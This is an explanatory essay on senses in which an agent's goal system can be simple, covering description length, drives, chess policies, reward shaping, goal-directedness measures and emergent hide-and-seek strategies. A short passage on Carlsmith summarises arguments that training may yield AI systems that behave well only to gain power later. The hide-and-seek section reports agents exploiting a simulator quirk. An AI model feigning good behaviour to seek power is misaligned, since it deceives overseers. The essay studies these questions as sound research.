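# What it means for a goal system to be simple: description length, number of drives and dependence on concepts

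## What can be simple in a goal system

A goal system is everything in an agent that determines which outcomes it pursues, as distinct from what the agent believes and how it plans. An agent may be a person, an animal, a machine or a computer program. Philosophers and computer scientists often call goal systems simple or complex. By "simple", some mean that a short text could state the goal in full. Others mean that the agent has few separate motives, or that it behaves in an uncomplicated way.

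A thermostat looks simple in all these respects, with one set temperature, one motive and two actions. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) chose it because what we involve in talking about a machine's goals is clear in such a small case. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree warmer than the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree cooler, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

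Even in a thermostat, "simple" could describe the goal, the motive, the rule or the behaviour. If the dial is set to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the goal is a room close to 68. The motive is the pull toward that temperature, and nothing else in the device competes with it. The rule is that the switch closes when the temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70, which Bennett states in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* without mentioning 68 as a goal. The behaviour is a record of the times at which the furnace started and stopped over a particular winter. The goal and the rule each take a line to write down, while the record may fill a notebook and will be about as irregular as the weather.

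Bennett argues that a single mechanism accounts for everything the thermostat does, so we can explain its behavior without the goal. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* also describes an animal that seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those occasions, but they share a goal. The thermostat's goal and rule are easy to confuse because they are about equally short, which isn't true of the animal's.

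McCarthy also considered another description of the thermostat, in which it has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he thought it unclear which description was better. One of his general criteria for ascribing beliefs is to prefer the more economical ascription if it accounts for the same behaviour. An observer who applies this criterion will tend to report simple minds, because he has discarded the more elaborate descriptions in advance.

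### The parts of an agent

The world model is the part of an agent that represents how things are and predicts what will happen. The thermostat barely has one, since it registers the present temperature and predicts nothing. An ontology is the set of kinds of things and properties that an agent uses to model the world. The philosopher Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With other inputs and outputs, the same control device could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

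Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. With each addition, it could be used for fewer other jobs, until its internal states could hardly be about anything except the warmth of this room. The plain thermostat, by contrast, has the goal "keep the room at 68 degrees" only in the ontology of the people who installed it. McCarthy made a similar point about the thermostat's beliefs, saying that the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

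A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole history, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. For the thermostat, the number might be how many minutes in a winter the room stayed within two degrees of 68. A reward function instead assigns a number to each step, and designers build or train the agent to increase the sum over time. A policy is the full rule for what the agent does in every situation. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) formally treats a policy as a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.

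Their "Two Coins Game" shows that a policy can get longer while the reward function stays the same. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The entire reward function is that a right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. With fair coins the best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is right half the time, while each of the other guesses is right a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased, "none" or "two" may be better, and a player who doesn't know the bias does well to keep a count and adapt, which takes a longer policy.

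A list of rewards does not fully specify an agent's goal, because the goal also depends on how early rewards are weighed against late ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. The first agent has the higher total after 100 steps (about 90 versus 36), but the second does after 1,000 (about 936 versus 900). Which agent did better depends on the weighting, so the weighting is part of the goal system and should count toward the length of its description.

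A drive is a motive counted separately from the agent's other motives under a stated criterion. Without a criterion, the number of drives is arbitrary. An engineer who adds a humidity setting to the thermostat can describe the result as two drives, or as a single drive toward comfort with a formula that weighs warmth against dampness. One possible criterion comes from Dennett's remarks on people, which list survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment as basic desires and observe that citing any of them normally ends a series of "Why?" questions. By that test, a wish for money is not a drive if the person wants the money for food.

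### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of a goal is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given description language, such as a programming language or a set of basic concepts. A bit is one yes-or-no choice. If the thermostat's dial runs from 50 to 90 degrees in whole degrees, it has 41 positions. Six bits are enough to specify one of them to someone who already has the thermostat, its wiring and the scale of degrees.

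Theorists measure a goal by its shortest description, because any goal can be described at needless length. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal computer, meaning a computer that can run any program. Legg and Hutter give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which a short program can output by printing a zero a trillion times. A random string of the same length generally has no such shortcut, so the program has to contain more or less the whole string.

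Most strings, like the random one, cannot be compressed much, because there are too few short programs. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) states the standard bound that, among strings of n bits, at least a fraction 1 − 2^−c have a complexity of n − c or more. With c = 10, at most one string in 1,024 can be shortened by more than ten bits. To apply the measure to a goal, x can be a text that encodes the utility function. A utility function that ranked outcomes at random would then almost certainly have a long description, and the goals that people call simple are rare among all possible goals.

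The conditional form, K(x | y), is the number of bits needed to specify x for someone who already has y. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, explains it as sending x to a friend who knows y, so that the message can be shorter. For example, specifying a ten-digit telephone number with no pattern takes about 33 bits, but only about 10 if the recipient has a directory of a thousand entries that includes it, because the message only has to identify the entry. Describing the directory also takes bits. Shen proves that describing x and y together takes about as many bits as describing y and then describing x given y, apart from a small logarithmic term. Having y can therefore shorten the description of x by roughly K(y) at most. Likewise, a stock of concepts can make the description of a goal much shorter, but the saving is never much larger than the number of bits needed to describe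 the concepts.

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Shen's proof is a formal version of an old paradox about "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve words. If a program could compute K, another program could use it to search through the strings and print the first one whose complexity exceeds some large number m. This second program would contain only a search routine of fixed length and the number m, which takes about 30 bits to write down if m is a billion. For a large enough m, the program would be far shorter than m bits, but it would print a string that no program of m bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction.

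Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes how to approach K(x) from above. One runs every program up to about the length of x for a limited number of steps, records the length of the shortest that has printed x, then repeats this with more steps. The recorded length never rises and eventually reaches K(x), but in general nobody can tell when it has, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x.

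This makes it harder to prove that a goal is complex than that it is simple. Finding a short program for a goal shows that the goal is simple, but searching and failing shows very little. Shen reports a stronger result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, that every formal theory whose theorems are all true has a limit above which it cannot prove a lower bound on any particular string's complexity. Shen roughly estimates that the limit is at most 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory. A string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above that, but arithmetic and set theory cannot prove it. So a claim that a particular goal's shortest description exceeds the limit must rest on something weaker than proof.

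In practice, people estimate description length by the size of a compressed file. Vitányi defends this for natural data, assuming that such data contain no hidden mathematical constructs like the digits of pi, which look patternless to a compressor although a short program generates them. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that an agent's goals meet that assumption.

### Three notions of a simple goal system

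With these terms in hand, the three notions can be stated more exactly.

- Length of the goal: the description length of the utility function or reward function, given whatever concepts one assumes to be already in place.
- Number of drives: how many motives the agent has, by a stated criterion for telling one from another.
- Behavioural complexity: how complicated the agent's actions are, measured without reference to the goal behind them.

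A system can easily be simple in one respect and complex in another. A machine whose only aim is to reproduce one particular random string of a million bits has a single drive, but its goal takes about a million bits to describe. A cat may have a dozen drives yet do almost nothing during an hour of sleep.

Legg and Hutter describe an extreme case of idle behaviour, in an environment that has a rich set of relationships between actions and observations but always gives the maximum reward, whatever the agent does. Every policy is then optimal, including one that does nothing. Someone who watched an agent sit still there could not tell how long a description its goal needed.

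If K is used to measure behavioural complexity, an agent's behaviour can count as simple even when a table of what it does in each situation would fill a library. Shen shows that applying a fixed computation to a string can raise its complexity by no more than a constant. So if an agent uses a short planning program to work out its policy from a short goal and a short world model, those three items together are a short description of the policy. K does not count running time. A measure of behaviour that distinguishes the table from the short program has to count something else, such as the size of the table or the variety of the actions.

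Of these notions of simplicity, the length of the goal depends most on the choice of concepts. The goal "keep the room at 68 degrees" is short for anyone who has the concepts of a room and of temperature, but long for someone who must first define both in terms of the positions and speeds of molecules. Changing the description language can therefore change the length, though only by a bounded amount for universal computers. If the agent's own ontology changes, it can become unclear what the old goal refers to. Legg and Hutter expect the bounded difference in length to be small for reasonable machines. Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments*, is less sure that it can be ignored, and his caution seems right for a goal only a few dozen bits long.

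Carlsmith discusses simplicity because some researchers argue that training favours AI systems with simple goals, which makes it more likely to produce systems that behave well in training only as a means to gaining power later. He finds that such discussions are often vague about which notion of simplicity they use. He also sets aside the sense in which "simple" just means "likely beforehand". If a thousand townspeople are equally suspect, "the murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because it is more probable, which has no bearing on anyone's goals.

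The older question of whether a very capable reasoner could keep a simple goal is vague in the same way. If "simple" means short, the question is whether better concepts lengthen the goal, shorten it or leave it unchanged. If it means having few drives, the question is whether reasoning adds motives or merges them. If it describes behaviour, the answer is nearly trivial, since a better planner will often act in more complicated ways to pursue the same end.

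## A chess program: a short goal and a long policy

The goal of a chess program, to checkmate the opponent, fits in a few words. The policy is much longer, because a strong player needs a good reply in a vast number of positions. In some programs the replies come from a neural network, which is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The designers write a test that recognises checkmate and a training program that plays games and adjusts the parameters according to who won.

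### Three lengths in one system

In the 2020 essay *Goals and short descriptions*, Michele Campolo argues that a goal is a short description of an agent's policy. A commenter gave rough sizes for the parts of a system like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The test for checkmate might take 100 bytes of machine code and the training code 50,000 bytes, while a trained network with a billion parameters might take a billion bytes. The commenter asked which of these was the complexity of the trained player.

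A hundred bytes is plausible only if the test can call on the rules of chess. A king is in checkmate if it is under attack and no legal move ends the attack, so the test depends on how every piece moves. The 100-byte figure is therefore a conditional description length, which assumes the rules are already available. Very small chess programs give an idea of how much the rules add. ChessBase's *The world's smallest chess engines* reports that Olivier Poudade fitted a chess engine, BootChess, into 487 bytes. The previous record holder took 672 bytes and, according to Chess Daily News' *Smallest ever chess program*, lacked castling, queening and en passant capture. The goal and the rules together therefore probably take hundreds of bytes.

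The count also depends on the processor. *Lean Introduction*, an account of another attempt at a tiny chess program, explains that the 8086 processor has a richer instruction set than a typical 8-bit processor and needs more bytes for an average instruction. An equivalent program for the 8-bit processor would be substantially smaller. That difference could matter a good deal for a 100-byte goal, but hardly at all for a billion-byte network.

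A test for checkmate also leaves out draws. Campolo's reward is 1 for a won position and 0 for everything else, so a draw is worth no more than a loss. A player with that goal should take any gamble to avoid a draw, whereas a player who values a draw at half a win should often accept one. Stating the value of a draw takes a few bytes, but recognising every draw takes more. One of the rules depends on whether the same position has occurred three times, so the test needs the history of the game as well as the board.

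The figure for the network is realistic. One research team trained chess networks of up to 270 million parameters that choose moves without search. The networks reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on the website Lichess. At four bytes per parameter, a common format, the largest network fills about 1.1 billion bytes.

Even a small part of such a network can be much longer than the goal. The Chessprogramming wiki describes the part of AlphaZero's network that estimates who is winning. It reduces the board to one number per square, passes these 64 numbers to a layer of 256 units and combines the results into a single estimate. The connections alone require 64 × 256 + 256 = 16,640 parameters. At one byte each, they are more than 160 times as long as the checkmate test.

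The training code is longer than the goal because it contains instructions for learning. *AlphaZero Chess*, the description of an openly published network of the same type, lists a warm-up period for the search and a limit on the length of practice games that rises from 200 to 400 single moves. These settings affect how well and how quickly the program learns, but they are not part of its goal.

### Why running time matters

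The Kolmogorov complexity of the trained player is the length of the shortest program that plays exactly as it does. That length is at most about 50,000 bytes, even though the network fills a billion bytes, because a program only slightly longer than the training code can train the network and then use it to choose moves.

Training usually involves random choices, so the program has to include the few-byte starting number that the computer uses to generate them. It also has to include any outside data. AlphaZero needed none because it started from random parameters and produced its own games. The 270-million-parameter networks learned from a large collection of examples, so the bound for them has to include that collection or a program that generates it.

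Like the digits of pi, the parameters would probably have no pattern that an ordinary compressor could detect, so the compressed file would still take up most of the billion bytes. Someone who had only the network would have no practical way to discover that 50,000 bytes were enough to specify it.

The commenter conceded the point about Kolmogorov complexity, but explained that the original question was about the algorithms that run while the agent acts. Running time matters for those algorithms, because a chess program that had to repeat its training before its first move would be useless in a tournament. AlphaZero's training took 700,000 steps of 4,096 examples each, or about 2.9 billion examples. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and 64 more to train the network.

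*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* objects to Kolmogorov complexity on these grounds. It suggests the measure seems natural because programmers, whose time is worth more than the computer's, usually try to write short code.

One remedy is to add a time limit, for example by requiring the description of a player to be a program that chooses each move within a second on a particular machine. The training code is then too slow to qualify. The program has to contain the trained parameters, or something else that produces the same moves fast enough, and the best known description may again be close to a billion bytes.

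A milder remedy, which counts running time as well as program length, makes little difference. *Complexity distribution of agent policies* (Hernández-Orallo, 2013) mentions several alternatives to Kolmogorov complexity, including Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length and takes the smallest total. If training took 10^24 elementary steps, this would add about 80 bits, or ten bytes. Even visiting each of 10^44 chess positions once would add only about 146 bits. So a measure that counts running time can still give the trained player a short description, unless it limits the time or weights it heavily.

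Hernández-Orallo's own proposal is to compare how well policies of different lengths perform. An environment is easy if many short policies do well in it. Short programs can play chess, but not at the highest level. In *Show HN*, datavorous_ announced a chess engine that fits within 2 kilobytes and has a rating of about 1200. The network rated 2895 is about 500,000 times as long. This comparison is rough because the two ratings may not be on the same scale, and other programs gain strength by searching for longer without becoming larger.

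### Search and lookup tables

The simplest program that plays perfect chess uses minimax search. It gives every finished game a value, for example 1 if White has won, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black has won. It then works backwards, giving each earlier position the highest value among the positions that can be reached in one move if it is White's turn, or the lowest if it is Black's. White then chooses a move that leads to the highest value. These few lines and the rules of chess fully specify a perfect player, although no computer could finish the calculation.

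A lookup table that lists a move for every position could play the same moves without calculating anything. Campolo discusses a comparison by the AI researcher Rohin Shah between a minimax program and a table that play the same winning strategy at tic-tac-toe. If the winning condition changes, the minimax program still plays well, but the table does not. For example, if three in a row now loses, the programmer can change one line of the minimax program to make it avoid completing rows, while the old table keeps completing them.

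Most lookup tables, like most strings, can't be shortened much. The table of perfect chess moves is an exception, because a program can generate it by running minimax on every position. The table's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore about that of the minimax program.

The difference between the table and the program does appear when the game grows. Campolo pointed out to the commenter that the same minimax program can play on a larger board once it has the new rules, whereas the table needs another entry for every new position. Campolo's essay makes the same argument about mazes. A reward of 1 at the exit and a small penalty everywhere else can be described in the same few words however large the maze is.

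A policy with a short program may also lack a short set of instructions that a person could follow. In tic-tac-toe, three rules in order of importance make a player unbeatable. Minimax for Go is about as short as minimax for tic-tac-toe, but people have long tried to write similar rules for Go in books, largely without success.

Since the whole policy depends on a short goal, a small mistake in the goal can change every move. Campolo compares the goal to a compressed file, in which one error can corrupt everything extracted from it. Reversing one sign in the value of a finished game makes the minimax program play to lose. By contrast, a wrong entry in the lookup table affects the move in only one position.

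Search is not a reliable sign of a goal. Shah, in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, says that an agent that searches for the best action by some measure intuitively has a goal, but he allows exceptions, such as an agent that picks actions beginning with the letter "A". He also thinks search for a built-in goal is unnecessary, since many people pursue goals without having one built into their brains. A short policy isn't enough to show a goal either. A program that always makes the same move is extremely short, but, as Campolo accepts, it does nothing to ensure that it can keep making that move.

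### One goal with many reward functions

A reward of 1 for checkmate and 0 for every other move gives a learner very little guidance, so designers often add points for progress, but careless additions can change the goal. If a program gets 1 point for checkmate and 9 for every queen it captures, it may score higher by letting the opponent promote pawns to queens and capturing those queens than by ending the game.

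In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add points safely, a technique known as reward shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. For a step from state s to state s′, add this amount to the reward:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the number that a reward's value is multiplied by for each step of delay. If γ is 1, the bonuses in a game are Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁), and so on. In their sum, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving Φ at the end minus Φ at the start. If designers set Φ to zero when the game is over, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) however the game went. The terms also cancel when γ is smaller. Every policy receives the same total bonus, so the bonuses don't change which policies are best.

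For chess, Φ could be the player's lead in material, with a queen worth 9 points. Capturing a queen adds 9 points to the reward, and losing one subtracts 9. If the player gives checkmate while a queen ahead, Φ falls from 9 to 0 and the bonus for the last move is −9. The game's total is still the 1 point for checkmate. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that adding any bonus without this form changes which policies are best in at least one environment.

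Φ can be arbitrarily complicated. If it assigned a random number to every chess position, the reward function would be far too long to store, but the best policies would still be those for winning at chess. The length of an arbitrary reward function is therefore a poor measure of the goal's length. A better measure is the length of the shortest equivalent reward function, though in practice, as with K, we can usually find only an upper limit.

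This equivalence applies to players that choose the best policy. A program that looks only two moves ahead will capture a queen if the reward includes material, but may not if only checkmate counts. Designers use shaping because it changes how imperfect learners behave. For an imperfect player, it is less clear that the long and short reward functions express the same goal.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are best either, even if the number has a million random digits. A measure of goals should ignore such changes. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score that does so, for how strongly an agent pursues a given utility function. The score is how much better one can predict the agent's choices by assuming that it pursues that utility function with some degree of skill than by guessing at random.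 A mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two directions.

They considered a simpler method, but with it, doubling the utilities would make the same mouse look more goal-directed. Multiplying the utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant to it, doesn't change their score. The number can be negative, so a chess player who always tries to lose scores as highly for the goal of winning as one who always tries to win. They mention a version that gives the player who tries to lose a negative score.

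### Why every policy can seem to have a goal

A chess program that picks a random move the first time it sees a position, and repeats that move whenever the position recurs, doesn't seem to be trying to win. But it plays perfectly under a reward function that gives 1 point for each move its policy prescribes and 0 for any other. Any policy has a reward function like this, so saying that an agent maximises some reward function doesn't rule out any behaviour.

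The score of MacDermott and colleagues does not remove this difficulty by itself. An agent gets the maximum score for a utility function when it follows the only policy that is optimal for that function. If the utility function rewards following a fixed policy, that policy is the only optimal one, so an agent that follows it also gets the maximum score. The result therefore depends on which utility functions the investigator considers.

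A preference for short reward functions favors "checkmate the opponent" over a reward for following a random policy, which has to contain the whole policy. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) why this preference is not enough to identify the reward function of an agent that also makes mistakes. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. An observer who sees only the policy has to guess both.

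Take a beginner at chess who often loses pieces by oversight. The natural explanation is that the beginner wants to win and plans badly. There are at least three others that fit every move:

- The beginner is a perfect planner whose reward is for making exactly these moves.
- The beginner wants nothing, and the planner produces these moves whatever the reward.
- The beginner has a penalty for making exactly these moves, and a planner that always seeks the lowest reward.

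In each of these explanations, one part contains the policy π and the rest takes only a few lines, so the total length is about K(π). No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running the planner on the reward function produces π, which means the two together describe it. The artificial explanations are therefore within a constant of the shortest possible. The true explanation may be just as short, but it can't be short enough to be identified by its length.

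Armstrong and Mindermann also argued, less formally, that the true explanation of a person's behaviour is likely to be longer than the artificial ones, because it has to separate what the person wants from their biases. The behaviour alone doesn't contain that information, so they concluded that an observer needs further assumptions, for example about which kinds of choices count as mistakes.

### Kosoy's definition

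The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a definition that rejects the artificial reward for a different reason. She compares how hard it is to specify the goal with how hard it is to specify a policy that does well by it. The two are about equally hard to specify if the reward simply lists the right moves, but the policy may be much harder if the reward is for checkmate.

A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and a prior ζ with the following property. For every policy π′ whose expected utility is at least as high as that of π,

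C(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + C(U) + g

The prior ζ is the agent's initial set of probabilities for how the world works. The terms have these meanings:

- C(π′) is the complexity of a rival policy that does at least as well as π. Since the inequality has to hold for every such rival, the simplest one decides the result.
- C(U) is the complexity of the utility function, which for chess might be the 800 bits of the checkmate test.
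- D(ζ₀‖ζ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here ζ₀ is a standard prior that gives every computable world some probability, and more to those with short descriptions.
- g is the margin that remains.

Suppose the simplest player as good as π has a complexity of 400,000 bits, U takes 800 bits and the divergence is 10 bits. Then g can be as high as 399,190. If U is the artificial reward for following π, C(U) is about the same as C(π), so g is close to zero. If U is zero everywhere, every policy does equally well, including a trivial one, so g is zero or negative.

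The margin also depends on skill. Many short programs can play as well as a beginner, so a beginner has a small g, even though their wish to win may be as definite as a champion's. We therefore can't use Kosoy's definition alone to decide whether a weak player has a goal.

Kosoy first thought that K would not work, because "the optimal policy for U and ζ" is itself a description of the policy, with a length of about K(U) + K(ζ). By that reasoning, a policy could never be much more complex than its goal and prior. She therefore made the measure C a weighted sum that includes the length of a program that builds the agent and the time and memory needed to build and run the agent. C uses the logarithms of the running times, so trying all combinations of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits down.

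The result for chess depends strongly on the weights. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit, exhaustive search still has a low total, as it did with Levin's measure. Perfect play then takes only a few hundred bytes of code plus a few hundred bits for running time, so g can't exceed a few thousand. A margin of 399,190 is possible only if computation is weighted much more heavily.

Kosoy later corrected her view of K and gave a version of the definition that uses K in place of C. The standard prior ζ₀ combines all computable worlds, but no program can compute ζ₀. For an agent with this prior, there may be no program that computes the optimal policy, so the margin can be infinite. The correction makes little difference for an agent that only plays chess. Chess is finite and its rules are computable, so a short search program can play perfectly given enough time.

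A reader objected that a small wrapper can always turn a reward function into a policy. For the artificial reward, the wrapper is just the instruction "do whatever earns the point", so the policy is never much more complex than the reward. Kosoy replied that this is true of the artificial reward and is why her definition gives it a margin near zero. Other reward functions can have policies far more complex than the functions themselves. A wrapper for checkmate has to find the winning moves, which makes the policy much more complex if the complexity measure counts computation heavily.

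The divergence term seems less secure. Kosoy intended it to stop anyone from building the policy into the prior, for example by assuming that every departure from π leads to disaster. The term gives an infinite penalty to a prior that is certain of this. But a prior that gives the disaster a probability of 99.9% and leaves 0.1% to ζ₀ adds a penalty of at most about 10 bits, however long π is. Any policy that does as well as π would then have to follow it closely, so even a long random policy seems to get a large margin. Exchanging ζ₀ and ζ in the divergence would help, because the penalty would then rise with the length of the disaster assumption.

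Kosoy also conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent policy nearly determines its own goal and prior, which would go against Armstrong's conclusion. She later said her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might hold. She wanted to observe an agent with limited computing power and produce a policy that pursues the same goal with more of it, which is somewhat different from identifying a hidden goal.

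Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a more practical definition, which they describe as similar to a simplified version of Kosoy's. One way to produce a policy is to choose one at random. Another is to choose a random reward function and then a nearly optimal policy for it. A policy is goal-directed to the extent that the second method is more likely to produce it than the first. In one version, the rewards are sparse, meaning that all but a few states or moves have a reward near zero.

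Xu and Rivera's small test environments had 10 states and 4 actions, which allows 4^10, or 1,048,576, fixed policies. If one in a thousand random reward functions produced a particular policy, that policy's score would be about 1,049. Xu and Rivera also trained a classifier to distinguish optimal policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less often.

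Sparse rewards are easier to work with than rewards with short descriptions because anyone can count the states that carry a reward, but the two properties often don't occur together. A reward for each of a thousand randomly chosen chess positions is sparse but takes a long list to specify. A reward of one point for every piece on the board takes one line to specify but applies to almost every position.

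## An ant and a game of hide-and-seek: complicated behaviour from simple goals

An ant walking home across a beach leaves an irregular track as it goes around a pebble, turns aside at a steep ridge of sand and then heads roughly for home again. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described such a track in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) and argued that its complexity comes mostly from the beach. The ant needs only a rough sense of where home is and a few ways of getting past obstacles. Simon suggested that much the same is true of people.

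We can put his point in terms of description length. Suppose the ant follows a fixed rule and makes no random choices. Anyone who has the rule, a map of the beach and the starting point can work out the track, so K(track) is at most about K(rule) + K(beach) + K(start). If the track takes 10,000 bits to describe, and the rule and starting point together take 200, the beach must account for at least about 9,800. On a flat beach, the same rule would produce a straight line, which takes very few bits to describe.

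An observer who sees only the track can't tell a simple ant on rough sand from a complicated ant on flat sand. The observer has to change the beach and see what happens to the track.

### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained software agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders played against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. The agents could move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it.

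A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 40% of them, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward for hiding or seeking. At each step after that, the hiders received a reward of 1 if all of them were out of sight, and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. An agent that went too far outside the play area received −10.

This rule is short, although, like the test for checkmate, it relies on something already in place, in this case the simulator's calculation of who can see whom. No part of it concerns boxes or ramps. Even so, the agents went through six strategies as they played against each other:

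1. The hiders ran away and the seekers chased them.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them.
3. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to move ramps up to the shelters and get in over the top.
4. About 10 million games later, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
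5. After 380 million games in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.
6. The hiders responded by locking all the spare boxes before they built.

Riding a box worked because a quirk in the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the ground, and a box in its grip moved with it. Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth strategy to be the last, so even they did not foresee what their reward rule would lead to.

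Learning from the short rule took a great deal of training. The standard network had 1.6 million parameters and needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion steps, to reach the fourth strategy. This took 34 hours on a large distributed system. When the researchers cut the training batches to a quarter or an eighth of their standard size, training never converged.

Baker and colleagues identified the strategies by watching games, and backed this up with counts of how the agents used objects in three training runs. When the hiders started to build, they moved and locked many more boxes before the seekers were released. Ramps moved more during the main part of the game once the seekers had learned to use them. The evidence for box riding is weaker, since box movement rose only slightly. The researchers noted that such counts can be ambiguous, because the distance a box moves doesn't show where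 it went. Reward was no better as a guide, since the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time.

The researchers also gave the trained agents five new tasks. On three of them, including one where the agent had to lock a box and return to where it had started, agents from hide-and-seek learned faster and did slightly better than untrained networks and networks trained to explore. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than untrained networks and ended at the same level. This result counts against the idea that the hiders had acquired a goal of building shelters. Whatever they had learned about shelters was tied closely to the original game.

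### Changing the surroundings

Baker and colleagues also trained agents with the same reward in plainer surroundings, which is close to the test needed for the ant. In one version, a single hider faced a single seeker with seven boxes of fixed shapes. All six strategies still appeared if the walls varied from game to game. Without walls, only two appeared, and the hiders ran away and used boxes as movable shields. With larger teams and more varied boxes, but still no walls, four appeared.

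The number of strategies is a crude measure of complexity, but it fell when the surroundings became simpler, even though the reward stayed the same, which supports Simon's view.

The comparison with the ant is imperfect, because a beach doesn't respond to an ant. In hide-and-seek, a large part of each team's surroundings is the other team, which is also learning. The seekers' success led the hiders to lock the ramps, which created a new obstacle. The agents also changed, unlike Simon's ant, which follows the same rule on every beach. Training repeatedly altered the 1.6 million parameters that controlled the agents. Some of the complexity was therefore in the agents by the end, even if a much shorter training program could regenerate it, as with the chess program.

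Another experiment in the same study shows that how designers describe an agent's surroundings can matter as much as the surroundings themselves. It replaced the hide-and-seek reward with one for reaching situations the agents had rarely been in before. The reward was 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of earlier visits, an even shorter rule. When a "situation" meant only the positions of the boxes, the agents moved the boxes a lot. When it also included the boxes' rotation and speed, the agents moved them much less, because there were so many new situations that they could find one without doing anything a person would find interesting.

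### Execution complexity

Baker and colleagues expected that statistics such as box movement would become difficult and laborious to design as simulated worlds grew. Other researchers have since used measures of behaviour that don't depend on a list of interesting objects.

One of these measures applies Kolmogorov complexity to what the agent does. Stefansson and Johansson (2021), in *Computing Complexity-aware Plans Using Kolmogorov Complexity*, define the execution complexity of a policy π from a starting state s₀ as

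C(s₀, π) = K(E(s₀, π))

where E(s₀, π) is the sequence of actions that the policy produces from that start. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the actions. For an ant on a flat beach, the program is "step forward 1,000 times". On rough sand the program may have to list most of the turns.

Stefansson and Johansson wanted robots to prefer simple behaviour, so they subtracted a constant β times the execution complexity from the total reward. This penalty makes planning harder. The usual method, dynamic programming, works backwards from the last step and adds the reward for each action to the best total available afterwards. It relies on rewards adding up step by step. Stefansson and Johansson proved that, for long enough sequences, execution complexity can't be split in this way into one part for the first action and another for the rest. The complexity an action adds depends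 on the pattern around it. One more step to the left adds almost nothing to a long run of left steps, but it breaks the pattern in a run of right steps.

One of their algorithms avoids the problem by first finding every action that is optimal when complexity is ignored, then searching among the optimal sequences for a simple one. There may be many optimal sequences. For example, a robot that has to go eight squares east and eight squares north on an open grid has 12,870 shortest routes. They all serve the goal equally well, but "eight east, then eight north" is easier to describe than nearly all the others. So the goal and the surroundings together may not determine how complex the behaviour is.

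High execution complexity also doesn't imply an elaborate goal. An agent that chooses every step by tossing a coin may have no goal at all, yet it will almost certainly produce a sequence that no program can shorten much. Stefansson and Johansson exclude this case by considering only policies without random choices. In practice, one can usually find only an upper bound on execution complexity, as with K.

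### Policy complexity

Another measure ignores the order of the actions and considers how much they depend on the agent's situation. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, take it from earlier work in cognitive science and call it policy complexity. It is the mutual information between states S and actions A:

I(S;A) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π(a|s) log₂ [π(a|s) / p(a)]

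Here p(s) is how often the agent is in state s, π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there, and p(a) is how often it takes action a overall. If the agent behaves the same way in every state, π(a|s) equals p(a), so the logarithm and the policy complexity are both zero. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits.

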